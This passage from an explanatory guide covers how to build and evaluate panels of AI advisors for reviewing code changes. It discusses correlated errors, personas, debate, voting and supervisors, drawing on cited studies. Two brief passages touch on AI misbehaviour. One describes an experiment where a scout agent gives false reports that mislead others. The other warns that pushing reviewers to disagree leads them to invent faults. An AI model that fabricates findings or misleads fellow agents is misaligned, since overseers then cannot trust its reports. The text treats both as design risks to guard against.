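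Differences in accuracy between members explain much of this poor record. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on harder questions. When Chen used six models of similar accuracy and compared a panel of three of them with three answers from the best one, the panel was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between panel members and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. On the mathematics test, the panel's advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

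### A paired trial of two panels

An effective number describes one panel's shared mistakes. To choose between two panels, the engineer has to compare their final answers. In a paired trial, both panels judge the same past changes, so neither gets a harder set.

The engineer first divides the changes into a development set and a test set, keeping related changes in the same set. The engineer uses the development set to choose the advisors, prompts, pooling rule and any recalibration, then fixes these choices before running the panels on the test set. Anyone who adjusts a panel after seeing its test results needs new changes to test it on.

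Both panels should have the same budget. If five calls to the varied panel's models cost as much as eight calls to the similar panel's model, the similar panel should get eight calls. Costs can differ by much more than that. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. The decision models were significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons.

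The trial also needs a single-model baseline. The engineer picks the model that does best on the development set, recalibrates it the same way as the panels, and uses the whole budget on it, for example by averaging repeated answers. Without this baseline, the engineer might choose the better of two panels when a single model would have beaten both.

The engineer scores each final probability with the Brier score and, for every change, subtracts one panel's score from the other's. The average difference estimates which panel is better. If the differences have a standard deviation of s over n unrelated changes, the average has a standard error of s/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of it. If several changes belong to the same release, they are not independent, so the engineer should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole releases.

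Rao and Callison-Burch sort such comparisons into three outcomes. They count two judges as different if the 95% interval excludes zero, and as equivalent if a 90% interval lies entirely within a small margin around zero. Otherwise they call the result inconclusive. They set their margin of five percentage points after seeing the data. The engineer should set one beforehand, based on how large a difference would matter to the bank.

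The trial needs about (2.8 × s/Δ)² changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the 5% significance level. The table uses s = 0.15, which is plausible if the two panels' probabilities typically differ by about 20 points. The engineer can estimate the actual value of s from the development set.

| True difference in Brier score | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
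| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.002 | 44,100 |

The last row is the difference between the five-member similar and varied panels in the earlier worked example. Detecting it would take 44,100 comparable changes to the code that handles refunds, which is more than any bank will have. With several hundred changes, the engineer can detect a difference of about 0.02. If the result is inconclusive, the engineer can reasonably choose the panel that is cheaper or easier to maintain.

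Rare joint failures need to be counted separately, because a few faulty changes that every advisor passes will hardly affect the average Brier score. If the test set contains 100 faulty changes and at least one advisor objects to each, the true rate of joint failure could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 faulty changes without a joint failure. If one change in five is faulty, a random sample would need about 1,500 changes. The engineer can reach 300 sooner by including extra faulty changes, but must then reduce the total weight of faulty changes in the Brier score to one-fifth.

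## Finding advisors that err differently

Before using a paired trial to choose between two panels, the engineer needs candidate advisors whose errors are likely to differ. The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again. The engineer can also assign the model a persona, tell it to reason differently, show it different evidence, train it for the task, or use another developer's model. Each option changes some causes of an advisor's mistakes but not others.

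| Source of difference | What changes | What the advisors still share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking one model again | Chance variation between answers | All the model's gaps and habits |
| Assigned persona | Vocabulary, emphasis and sometimes assumptions | The model's knowledge and most of its habits |
| Different reasoning method | The steps, and so the slips along the way | The model's knowledge |
| Different evidence | What the advisor can notice | How the model misreads what it sees |
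| Task-specific training | Habits on that task | Gaps left by the original training |
| Another developer's model | Some of the training data, the training methods and the design | Public text that both developers used, and cases that are hard for every model |

Suppose an advisor's error has three unrelated parts: one that all models share, with variance c; one specific to the model, with variance m; and one that changes each time the model answers, with variance r. The expected squared error of an average is then

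- for k answers from one model: c + m + r/k
- for one answer from each of k models: c + (m + r)/k

Asking the same model repeatedly shrinks only r, while a varied panel also shrinks m. The next table uses a total variance of 0.04 and the correlations Chen measured, 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between answers from different models. These values give c = 0.0168, m = 0.0152 and r = 0.0080. The results are only illustrative because Chen's correlations are between right-or-wrong verdicts.

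| Panel | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.0400 |
| Five answers from one model | 0.0336 |
| Unlimited answers from one model | 0.0320 |
| One answer from each of two models | 0.0284 |
| One answer from each of five models | 0.0214 |

One answer from each of two models beats any number of answers from the first model alone, as long as the second is nearly as good. If the second model's error variance were above about 0.050, the engineer would do better to average many answers from the first.

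### Another developer's model

In the forecasting experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, the best panel of five forecasts drew on four models, and the third most accurate model, Grok 4, was the hardest to replace. The researchers also scored mixtures of three models at different weights. Blending GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Shifting weight to a gpt-oss-120b they had trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points, and the best mixture gave that model 56% of the weight.

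The developer was a poor guide to which model would add most, since GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, while Gemini 3 Pro comes from a different developer. The researchers collected the evidence in advance and gave every model the same material, so the differences came from how each model judged it.

The least accurate advisor can be the hardest to replace. Suppose advisors A and B each have an error variance of 0.040, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Advisor C has an error variance of 0.045, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with A's and with B's. The engineer can use only two of the three.

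| Advisor left out | Best remaining pair | Error variance of the pair | Cost of leaving the advisor out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | 0.0276 | |
| A | B and C | 0.0276 | 0 |
| B | A and C | 0.0276 | 0 |
| C | A and B | 0.0360 | 0.0084 |

Losing either A or B does no harm because each can replace the other, but losing both would leave only C, with a variance of 0.045. Likewise, a panel that can do without either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro may still need one of them.

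Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If replacing a model typically changed the score on a question by 10 points, the average over 113 questions would have a standard error of about 0.9. Grok 4's contribution of 1.7 points would then be suggestive, and the specially trained model's 0.6 could easily be chance. The scoring also put repeated answers at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged three answers from each model before scoring any panel, so giving a model a second place on the panel could not reduce its random error further. The researchers work at Mantic, a forecasting company, and one of the five models was their own.

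### Two weaker models against the best one

The strongest model may be too expensive, or a bank may not be allowed to send it confidential code. Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker forecasters could replace it. In 11 of their 16 groups, at least one weaker pair, combined in a linear pool with learned weights, matched or beat the group's strongest model. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score, and in 15 of them a pair did so even though neither member did alone. With three weaker models instead of two, the number of groups in which a combination matched or beat the strongest model rose from 11 to 12, but with four or five it was 11 again.

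A learned pool also rescales the forecasts, so it might succeed because it recalibrates them rather than because the second model adds useful information. To test this, the researchers recalibrated each weaker model alone, using Platt scaling with an added constant. The best recalibrated model matched the group's strongest model in seven of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only two. Recalibrating one model can therefore provide some of the benefit of a pair, but seldom all of it.

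This control favours the pairs in two ways. The largest group contained 136 weaker pairs but only 17 weaker single models, and the researchers picked the best of each on the test questions, so the best pair was more likely than the best single model to score well by chance. They also did not recalibrate the strongest model, though recalibration might have improved it too.

The fitted weights are another reason for caution. Pairs beat the strongest model most clearly in five groups of models, all released before mid-2025. In those groups, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so when both members forecast 90%, the pooled forecast is only 60% to 71%. In a further comparison on a larger set of shared questions, one successful pair had weights of 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.07 for Llama 3 70B, so its pooled forecasts were little more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scaled down.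 The control used Platt scaling, which works on log odds, so it did not directly test this kind of rescaling.

Several groups of newer models provide cleaner evidence. In one, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received weights of 0.53 and 0.49, and together they beat Grok 4.1 Fast, the strongest model in the group. The gain was smaller, but rescaling explains little of it because the weights add up to about 1.

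In 14 of the 16 groups, the best pair under the linear pool combined models from different developers. Most of the available pairs did too, so this is only weak evidence that the developer matters. Peng and colleagues also tested pairs of models whose weights anyone can download, which a bank could run on its own computers. Such a pair matched or beat a closed model in three of the ten groups where the comparison was possible.

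### Learned weights and leaked outcomes

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models estimate probabilities for questions from the prediction market Manifold, without letting them search for information. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions to combine the 15 estimates.

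| Method | Brier score on 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |

Both learned pools beat every individual model, but only the logistic regression beat answering 50% every time, and not by much. It did add some resolution, giving a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance. Douven reports no comparison with recalibrated individual models, so the advantage may come largely from making overconfident estimates more cautious.

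Douven argues that the logistic regression exploited differences between the models' errors. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to receive larger weights, positive or negative. The rank correlation was 0.48, which falls just short of conventional statistical significance with only 15 models. A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of its weight.

Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so when one of those models raised its estimate, the pooled estimate fell. A model that reliably errs in a distinctive way can be informative even if nobody should follow its advice. But a regression that fits 15 weights to 160 questions can also fit noise.

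A simple formula scored 0.243, nearly as good as the logistic regression. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and passes the difference through a logistic curve. Since the difference always lies between −1 and 1, the formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. Some of its success must therefore come from avoiding extreme probabilities, and this effect is hard to separate from the benefit of contrasting the two models.

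The study gives stronger evidence that leaked outcomes affected the scores. On the original 208 questions, many of which had resolved before some models' training ended, the average of five small models run locally had a Brier score 36% higher than the average of ten cloud models. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

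Leaked outcomes can also make advisors look more different than they are. A model trained on data up to August 2025 may have seen outcomes that a model trained on data up to September 2024 had to predict. Their errors on those questions will differ, but that difference will disappear on new cases. An engineer who tests reviewers on well-known faults in open-source software could likewise choose a panel whose errors differ because its members have already seen different faults.

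### Training, evidence and method

The specially trained model in the forecasting experiment is the best sign that task-specific training can make a model's errors less like those of others. It isn't proof, because Aitchison and colleagues did not include gpt-oss-120b without the extra training, and its errors may already have differed from those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An engineer who trains a reviewer on the bank's own past changes should therefore test the original model as well. Training several reviewers on the same few hundred changes may make their errors more alike, because they would all learn from the same faulty labels.

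Giving advisors different evidence can reduce the errors they share because they all lack the same information. Changing the model can't supply that information. If a fault shows up only when the refund code runs with the live database's settings, a reviewer that can run the code on a copy of the database might find it, even if it is the same model as the reviewers that only read the code.

Dividing the existing evidence among advisors is less useful than giving them more of it. If one advisor reads only the code and another only the test logs, their errors will differ more, but together they know no more than one advisor who reads both carefully. Each will also be weaker than that advisor. Splitting the evidence makes sense when there is too much for one advisor to use well, or when one misleading document could sway the whole panel.

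The prediction market in Douven's study shows how much new evidence can improve forecasts. In August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, the market prices had a Brier score of 0.132 on the 208 questions. By the time the questions closed, the score had improved to 0.098. The plain average of the 15 models' forecasts, made without access to later news, scored 0.266.

A difference in reasoning is harder to identify. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and planning. They used software to turn each written explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the lists for each model. They sorted the models into three clusters based on these averages and chose the most typical member of each for a panel of Qwen 2.5 72B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

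On 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions, this panel was right 81 times, compared with 80 for all 25 models together. On a second benchmark, where many answers were lists or rankings, it scored 0.302, compared with 0.296 for the full set. It cost about a fifth as much. On each benchmark it beat about 83% of panels made by drawing one model at random from each cluster, which is not enough to rule out luck. A panel from a different clustering method did better on the first benchmark (83 right) but worse on the second (0.270). Clustering looks more useful for saving money than for improving accuracy.

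The experiment compared models whose reasoning already differed. Asking one model to reason in another style is a smaller change, and in Kohli's study, asking every judge to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Giving reviewers different tasks is more promising. One could read the refund code, a second could write and run tests, and a third could compare refund totals before and after the code change. A mistake in reading the code would not automatically affect the comparison of totals.

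### Personas

Personas are popular because they are so easy to set up. An engineer can tell five copies of a model to act as a security specialist, an accountant, a database administrator, a customer and an auditor, and will get five reviews that sound different. But the five may still miss the same faults, which matters more than how different they sound.

Personas often produce less variety than their descriptions suggest. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas described by attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each persona took a 44-question personality test that 2,058 people had also taken. With seven of the eight models, the personas' answers were more tightly clustered than the people's, and adding more personas did not close the gap. One model, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option 83.7% of the time.

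Extra training for role play made this worse. Coverage is the share of people in the human sample who had at least one persona with similar answers. It was 47% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 16% for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained on literary characters. Qwen3-32B reached 64%, while two role-play models built from it reached 56% and 38%. But the effect depended on the task, since CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most varied answers of any model on a set of 131 moral dilemmas.

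Models that followed their personas closely tended to exaggerate them. The gap between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait was several times larger than what psychologists would call a huge difference between groups of people. A reviewer told to be cautious might similarly raise every probability by a large amount. Its forecasts would differ from the others', but recalibration would remove most of the difference, because the persona would have shifted the model's starting point without changing what it detected in the code.

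In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested which kinds of prompt make a model's opinions more varied. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions on topics such as religion, economics and the ethics of AI. Yao used another model to extract the opinions from each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning. A one-sentence role, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the available increase in variety. Adding age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and reduced variety for some models.

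Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's word choices more random, had a negligible effect on variety, as did telling the model to consider diverse perspectives. The one-sentence role increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of these methods. A larger number of short personas also covered more opinions than a few detailed ones.

Those results are useful for someone who wants many ideas. Neither study measured whether personas make different mistakes, and there is reason to doubt that they do, because Tieman and Markou found that distance in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers.

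*I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a small test that did score accuracy. Ten copies of Opus 5 predicted which new posts on Hacker News, Reddit and X would become popular within 48 hours. Five had identical instructions. The other five had different roles and background information; they included an expert on each site, a historian of trends and one that knew nothing about recent events.

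On the first night, the five specialists explained their forecasts in very different terms, but their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.909, compared with 0.959 among the identical copies. On 26 of the 30 posts, all five specialists' probabilities were within five percentage points of each other. Over 14 nights, the specialists had a Brier score of 0.0225 and the copies 0.0275, and the specialists did better on nine nights. But a constant probability tied both groups, so neither showed any skill. Jozefiak attributes the lack of skill to a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15.

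Because so few posts became popular, the gap between the groups may only reflect how closely each matched the base rate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether personas reduce shared errors. It does show that five convincing explanations can accompany nearly the same probability, so an engineer should compare the probabilities before reading the reviews.

### The case against forcing disagreement

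An overseer might go further and reward advisors for disagreeing. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on nearly 600 groups of neural networks that sort inputs into categories. They trained the networks in each group together, with an added reward or penalty for making different predictions.

Rewarding disagreement improved groups of small networks but made groups of larger ones worse. Penalizing disagreement did the larger networks little harm and sometimes helped. The researchers attribute this to large networks being confident and correct on most cases. If five networks all assign the right answer a probability of 99%, they can't become much more different unless at least one becomes less accurate. The reward therefore does the most damage where the group was already doing well.

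Abe and colleagues also studied differences that did not reduce accuracy. They trained 304 networks separately and combined them into more than 1,000 groups. Groups that mixed designs did slightly better than groups with a single design, but switching to more powerful networks helped much more, even though the powerful networks disagreed less. An overseer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from upgrading every member than from looking for unusual ones.

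The networks in these experiments were far smaller than today's language models, and the explanation applies only where advisors are mostly confident and right. Disagreement can help more on a set of unusually hard code changes, where good reviewers are often wrong about the same changes. Jeffares and colleagues, in work that Abe and colleagues cite, found that one of these training methods can produce useless solutions even with small models.

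Evidence from language models supports this. Chetlapalli and colleagues also built a panel of 12 from the four models in each cluster whose reasoning differed most. On the benchmark with lists and rankings, it did worse than 947 of 1,000 random panels of the same size. Its performance on the yes-or-no questions was unremarkable. Some of the selected models may be unusual because they reason badly.

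Differences in reasoning were not harmful in general. The researchers examined 498 panels, comparing those of similar size. On the benchmark with lists and rankings, panels whose members reasoned more differently tended to score somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.21. There was no relationship on the yes-or-no questions. Even on the list-and-ranking benchmark, choosing the panel with the most varied reasoning did not reliably beat choosing one at random.

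An instruction such as "find something the other reviewers missed" has the same weakness as the training reward. Most changes to the refund code are sound, and a reviewer can obey the instruction on those only by inventing a fault. The engineer can instead ask every reviewer for its honest probability and look for difference when choosing the reviewers. The engineer starts with the most accurate recalibrated model, pairs it with each candidate in turn on the development set, refits the pool each time, and keeps the candidate that lowers the panel's Brier score the most. The engineer then repeats this with the enlarged panel until no candidate improves the score on cases held back from the fitting.

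## Whether advisors should confer before answering

The engineer now has five advisors and must decide how much of each other's work they may see. The engineer can collect independent answers and pool them with a formula, let the advisors discuss the change first, or give all five reviews to a supervisor, another AI system that writes the final answer. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one advisor knows and let advisors correct each other's mistakes. It can also spread one advisor's mistake to the rest, and no pooling formula can remove a mistake that all five share.

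### Facts that only one advisor has

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, but the group can find the right one by combining facts known to only one member each. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must decide where to evacuate people.

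All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
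- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts mean the bridge will probably flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is probably blocked. People can still reach North Hill by its driveway, so North Hill is the right choice. No agent can work this out alone, and none knows that the others have different facts.

To solve this problem, the agents have to exchange facts, not just pool their probabilities. Each agent's own evidence favours a wrong option, so averaging their probabilities also favours a wrong option, and extremising the average makes the panel more certain of it.

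People find it difficult to pool what they separately know, too. In experiments by Li and colleagues, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about facts everybody knew than about those only one member knew.

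Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a version in which four AI agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

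A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts, or because someone does and the others ignore them. Li and colleagues separated these causes by changing how agents communicated on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
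| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting agents to share them. In the two-round exchange, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

Longer discussions and larger groups did not make up for agents' failure to share information. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20. When group size varied, discussion raised its accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. Telling agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy on the three tasks only to 46.7%. The engineer should therefore require a list of findings in every review and pass the lists on automatically.

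### Would more committed advisors have spoken up?

Bernardo and Welch's argument for overconfident individuals applies when people can see what others have chosen, as advisors can when they confer. An advisor that gave extra weight to what it alone knew might keep pressing a fact that the others had overlooked.

But in a hidden profile, commitment would help only if an agent gave extra weight to its private fact, which is hard to do when it doesn't know which of its facts are private. An agent that is overconfident about its first verdict will instead hold out for the wrong option. Anthropic does not report testing more committed agents, and no published experiment appears to have tried overconfident ones on these tasks.

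The closest test is by Li and colleagues, who put agents in groups of four and told some to dissent. With one dissenter per group, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. This evidence is indirect, because an agent told to dissent may have no particular confidence in its own facts. The experiment also used only three tasks, which were unusually easy for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without dissenters, it scored 17.3% on the set of 18 tasks that included them.

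Babu and colleagues instead have a controller decide who speaks. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities. The controller can ask the agent furthest from the group's average to explain its view or challenge the leading answer, or ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Across 12 models, this led to better decisions than letting agents take turns in a fixed order. The method's statistical guarantee covers only a score for how well the discussion is going, and a discussion that scores well can still end in the wrong answer.

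Making agents more willing to believe a lone colleague may help them solve more hidden profiles, but one faulty or compromised colleague can then mislead them. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which gave false reports at a set rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The engineer should therefore ask advisors to attach something checkable to each fact, such as a line number or a test result.

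### What happens when a crowd sees its own estimates

Advisors may change their answers when they see other answers, even if they learn no new facts. Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that when people could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together but the crowd's error did not fall. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the danger that a group will appear to agree because its estimates have clustered more tightly around a value that may be far from the truth.

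This is consistent with the ambiguity identity. Suppose the three advisors who gave a faulty change a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of being faulty each move halfway toward their average, to 45%, 60% and 75%. Their average squared error and their spread both fall by 0.045, so the panel's squared error stays at 0.16.

The average advisor has therefore become more accurate, but the panel has gained nothing. This helps reconcile Lorenz's result with studies that find that individuals benefit. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions and then saw each other's answers. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and to 9.8 after the second.

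The panel's error does change if everyone moves toward one influential member. If the other two advisors move halfway toward the one who said 30%, the panel's average falls to 45% and its squared error nearly doubles, to 0.30. If they move halfway toward the one who said 90%, the error falls to 0.06. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reach a compatible conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, drawing on theory, simulations and four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helps depends jointly on how concentrated it is in a few people and how the crowd's initial estimates are distributed.

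*Improving Collective Estimations* suggests relying more on people who resist influence. That may work when people hold firm because they know something, but an AI advisor may hold firm regardless of what it knows. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had pairs and trios of models, including GPT-5.6 versions, debate 50 opinion questions. When the models were told to be friendly, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to be hostile. Yet in every set-up, the models' final choices matched their initial ones in more than 90% of comparisons.

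The result shows that a heated transcript is poor evidence that advisors have tested each other's views, so the engineer should record each advisor's probability before and after the discussion and compare the two. The result doesn't show whether the models were right to keep their positions, because these questions had no correct answers.

### Debate against an equal number of votes

In a typical AI debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. A majority vote on the last round's answers decides the result. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a simple model of why this may achieve little. In the model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has seen to its tallies.

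Suppose five agents each have a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three will give the right answer and two the wrong one. If each agent adds these answers to its tally, the tally becomes 9 to 6, which is still 60%. Accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average the agents become no more accurate. When agents based on Qwen2.5-7B debated for five rounds, their average accuracy rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 82.3% to 83.4%, but fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on school mathematics and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

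The model assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents their analysis alongside the tally model.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the tally model by having agents state a confidence and weight each other's answers by it. If the three right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and the two wrong ones with 0.6, the tally becomes 8.4 to 5.2, or 62% for the right answer. If the confidences are swapped, the share falls to 58%. Calibration matters more in a discussion than in a pool, because an overseer can correct an overconfident advisor's figure before pooling it but can't undo that advisor's influence on the others.

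Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and use it, and they started each debate from a more varied set of answers. The trained models beat a majority vote of the untrained ones on all eight tests. Some of that gain could come from training alone, but similar training without confidence scores did worse in 15 of 16 comparisons.

To see when discussion pays, it helps to count the cases it rescues and the cases it spoils. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain in accuracy over a vote on the initial answers as

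gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of cases where, before discussion, the majority is wrong but at least one advisor is right, and R is the fraction of those that discussion corrects. N is the share where every advisor is wrong, and I is the fraction of those that discussion corrects. V is the share where the majority is right, and L is the fraction of those where discussion leads to a wrong answer.

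Suppose the majority of the engineer's panel is right on 72 of 100 changes, at least one advisor is right on another 18, and all five are wrong on the remaining 10. If discussion corrects the majority on six of the 18 and one of the 10, but leads it to the wrong verdict on four of the 72, the panel ends up with three more correct verdicts. If discussion leads it to the wrong verdict on eight of the 72, the panel ends up with one fewer. A good panel has more correct verdicts to lose through discussion because its majority is usually right.

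A fair test should also compare debate with a method that uses the same number of answers, since three agents answering three times produce nine. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared such debates with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, using 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three tests where there was room to improve, but it did no better than the nine-answer vote. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat.

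Zhao and colleagues report a better result for debate. Ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, while a vote among 20 independent answers with the same model and a matched budget averaged 71.6%. Most of this lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Debate's average lead on the other seven sets was 0.8 points. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise finds that debate only slightly beats voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

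### Is it the discussion or the second look?

An advisor may change its answer after a debate because it saw other advisors' answers or because it had a chance to reconsider. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated these two effects in teams of up to 30 copies of a model. Each agent saw its teammates' answers in one condition, only its own previous answer in another, and answers to unrelated questions in a third.

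On hard mathematics problems, the agents' accuracy started at about 10%. Debate raised it by 16.4 points and reconsidering alone raised it by 18.2, so seeing colleagues' answers added nothing. Debate also removed most of the variety in the answers. After debating, 30 agents gave the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, compared with about six in the other two conditions. On two multiple-choice tests, they gave the equivalent of about 1.2 different answers after debating.

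This effective number measures how varied the answers are, not how accurate, so it would also be low if every agent had settled on the right answer. But the debating agents' answers became less varied without becoming more accurate than those of agents that worked alone. Mixing three model families raised the estimated limit on the effective number after debate from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics problems, and from 1.2 to 1.8–1.9 on the multiple-choice tests. Most of the models were small. All the agents also had the same information, so the study provides little evidence about panels whose members each know things the others don't.

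Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested stronger models on 202 forecasting questions from Metaculus. In groups of three, the models made private forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. A group's score is the logarithmic loss of its median forecast, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
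| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4% and the copies became slightly worse. The gain probably came from seeing a different model's reasoning, since a second look alone should have improved the copies too. But the evidence is weak. Only the change in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The extra information also did not improve the models' private forecasts, so the experiment could not show whether exchanging useful facts helps.

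Sharing work is less risky when the overseer can check the results. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a separate agent judging which findings were valid and new. The agents on the forum, using Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. About half of the 266 were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so an engineer with enough computation available should use both methods.

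### A supervisor that reads every answer

A supervisor system can compare the reasons of advisors who worked independently. Alur and colleagues tested three kinds of supervisor in the AIA Forecaster, each working from ten forecasts of the same event. The scores below were measured before the system's statistical correction.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No synthesis (a single forecast) | 0.1199 |
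| Supervisor picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first two supervisors did worse than a plain average. The one that had to pick a forecast chose one of the three worst of the ten on 7.2% of questions. The one that wrote its own forecast tended to overweight outliers. An engineer who asks a sixth model to read five reviews and give a verdict may therefore get a less accurate answer than one who averages the five reviews in a spreadsheet.

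Unlike the others, the successful supervisor was able to list the points on which the forecasts disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened, and search for evidence on each. It then gave a new forecast and rated its confidence in the change. The system used the new forecast only when that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the plain average.

The searching supervisor's lead over the average of the ten forecasts was 0.0015. Alur and colleagues got 0.1182 for a single forecast in one run and 0.1199 in another on the same questions, so chance differences between runs can be as large as that lead, although an average of ten should vary less. The supervisor also had evidence that the ten forecasters lacked, and the comparison doesn't show whether giving them more searches would have helped as much. Still, the design is sensible for code review, where a supervisor can often settle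 a disagreement by running a test.

### An order of work

The engineer can work in three steps to get most of the benefit of discussion while keeping a record of each advisor's independent view.

1. Each advisor reviews the change privately, states a probability of a fault, and lists its findings with something checkable for each. The engineer saves these answers.
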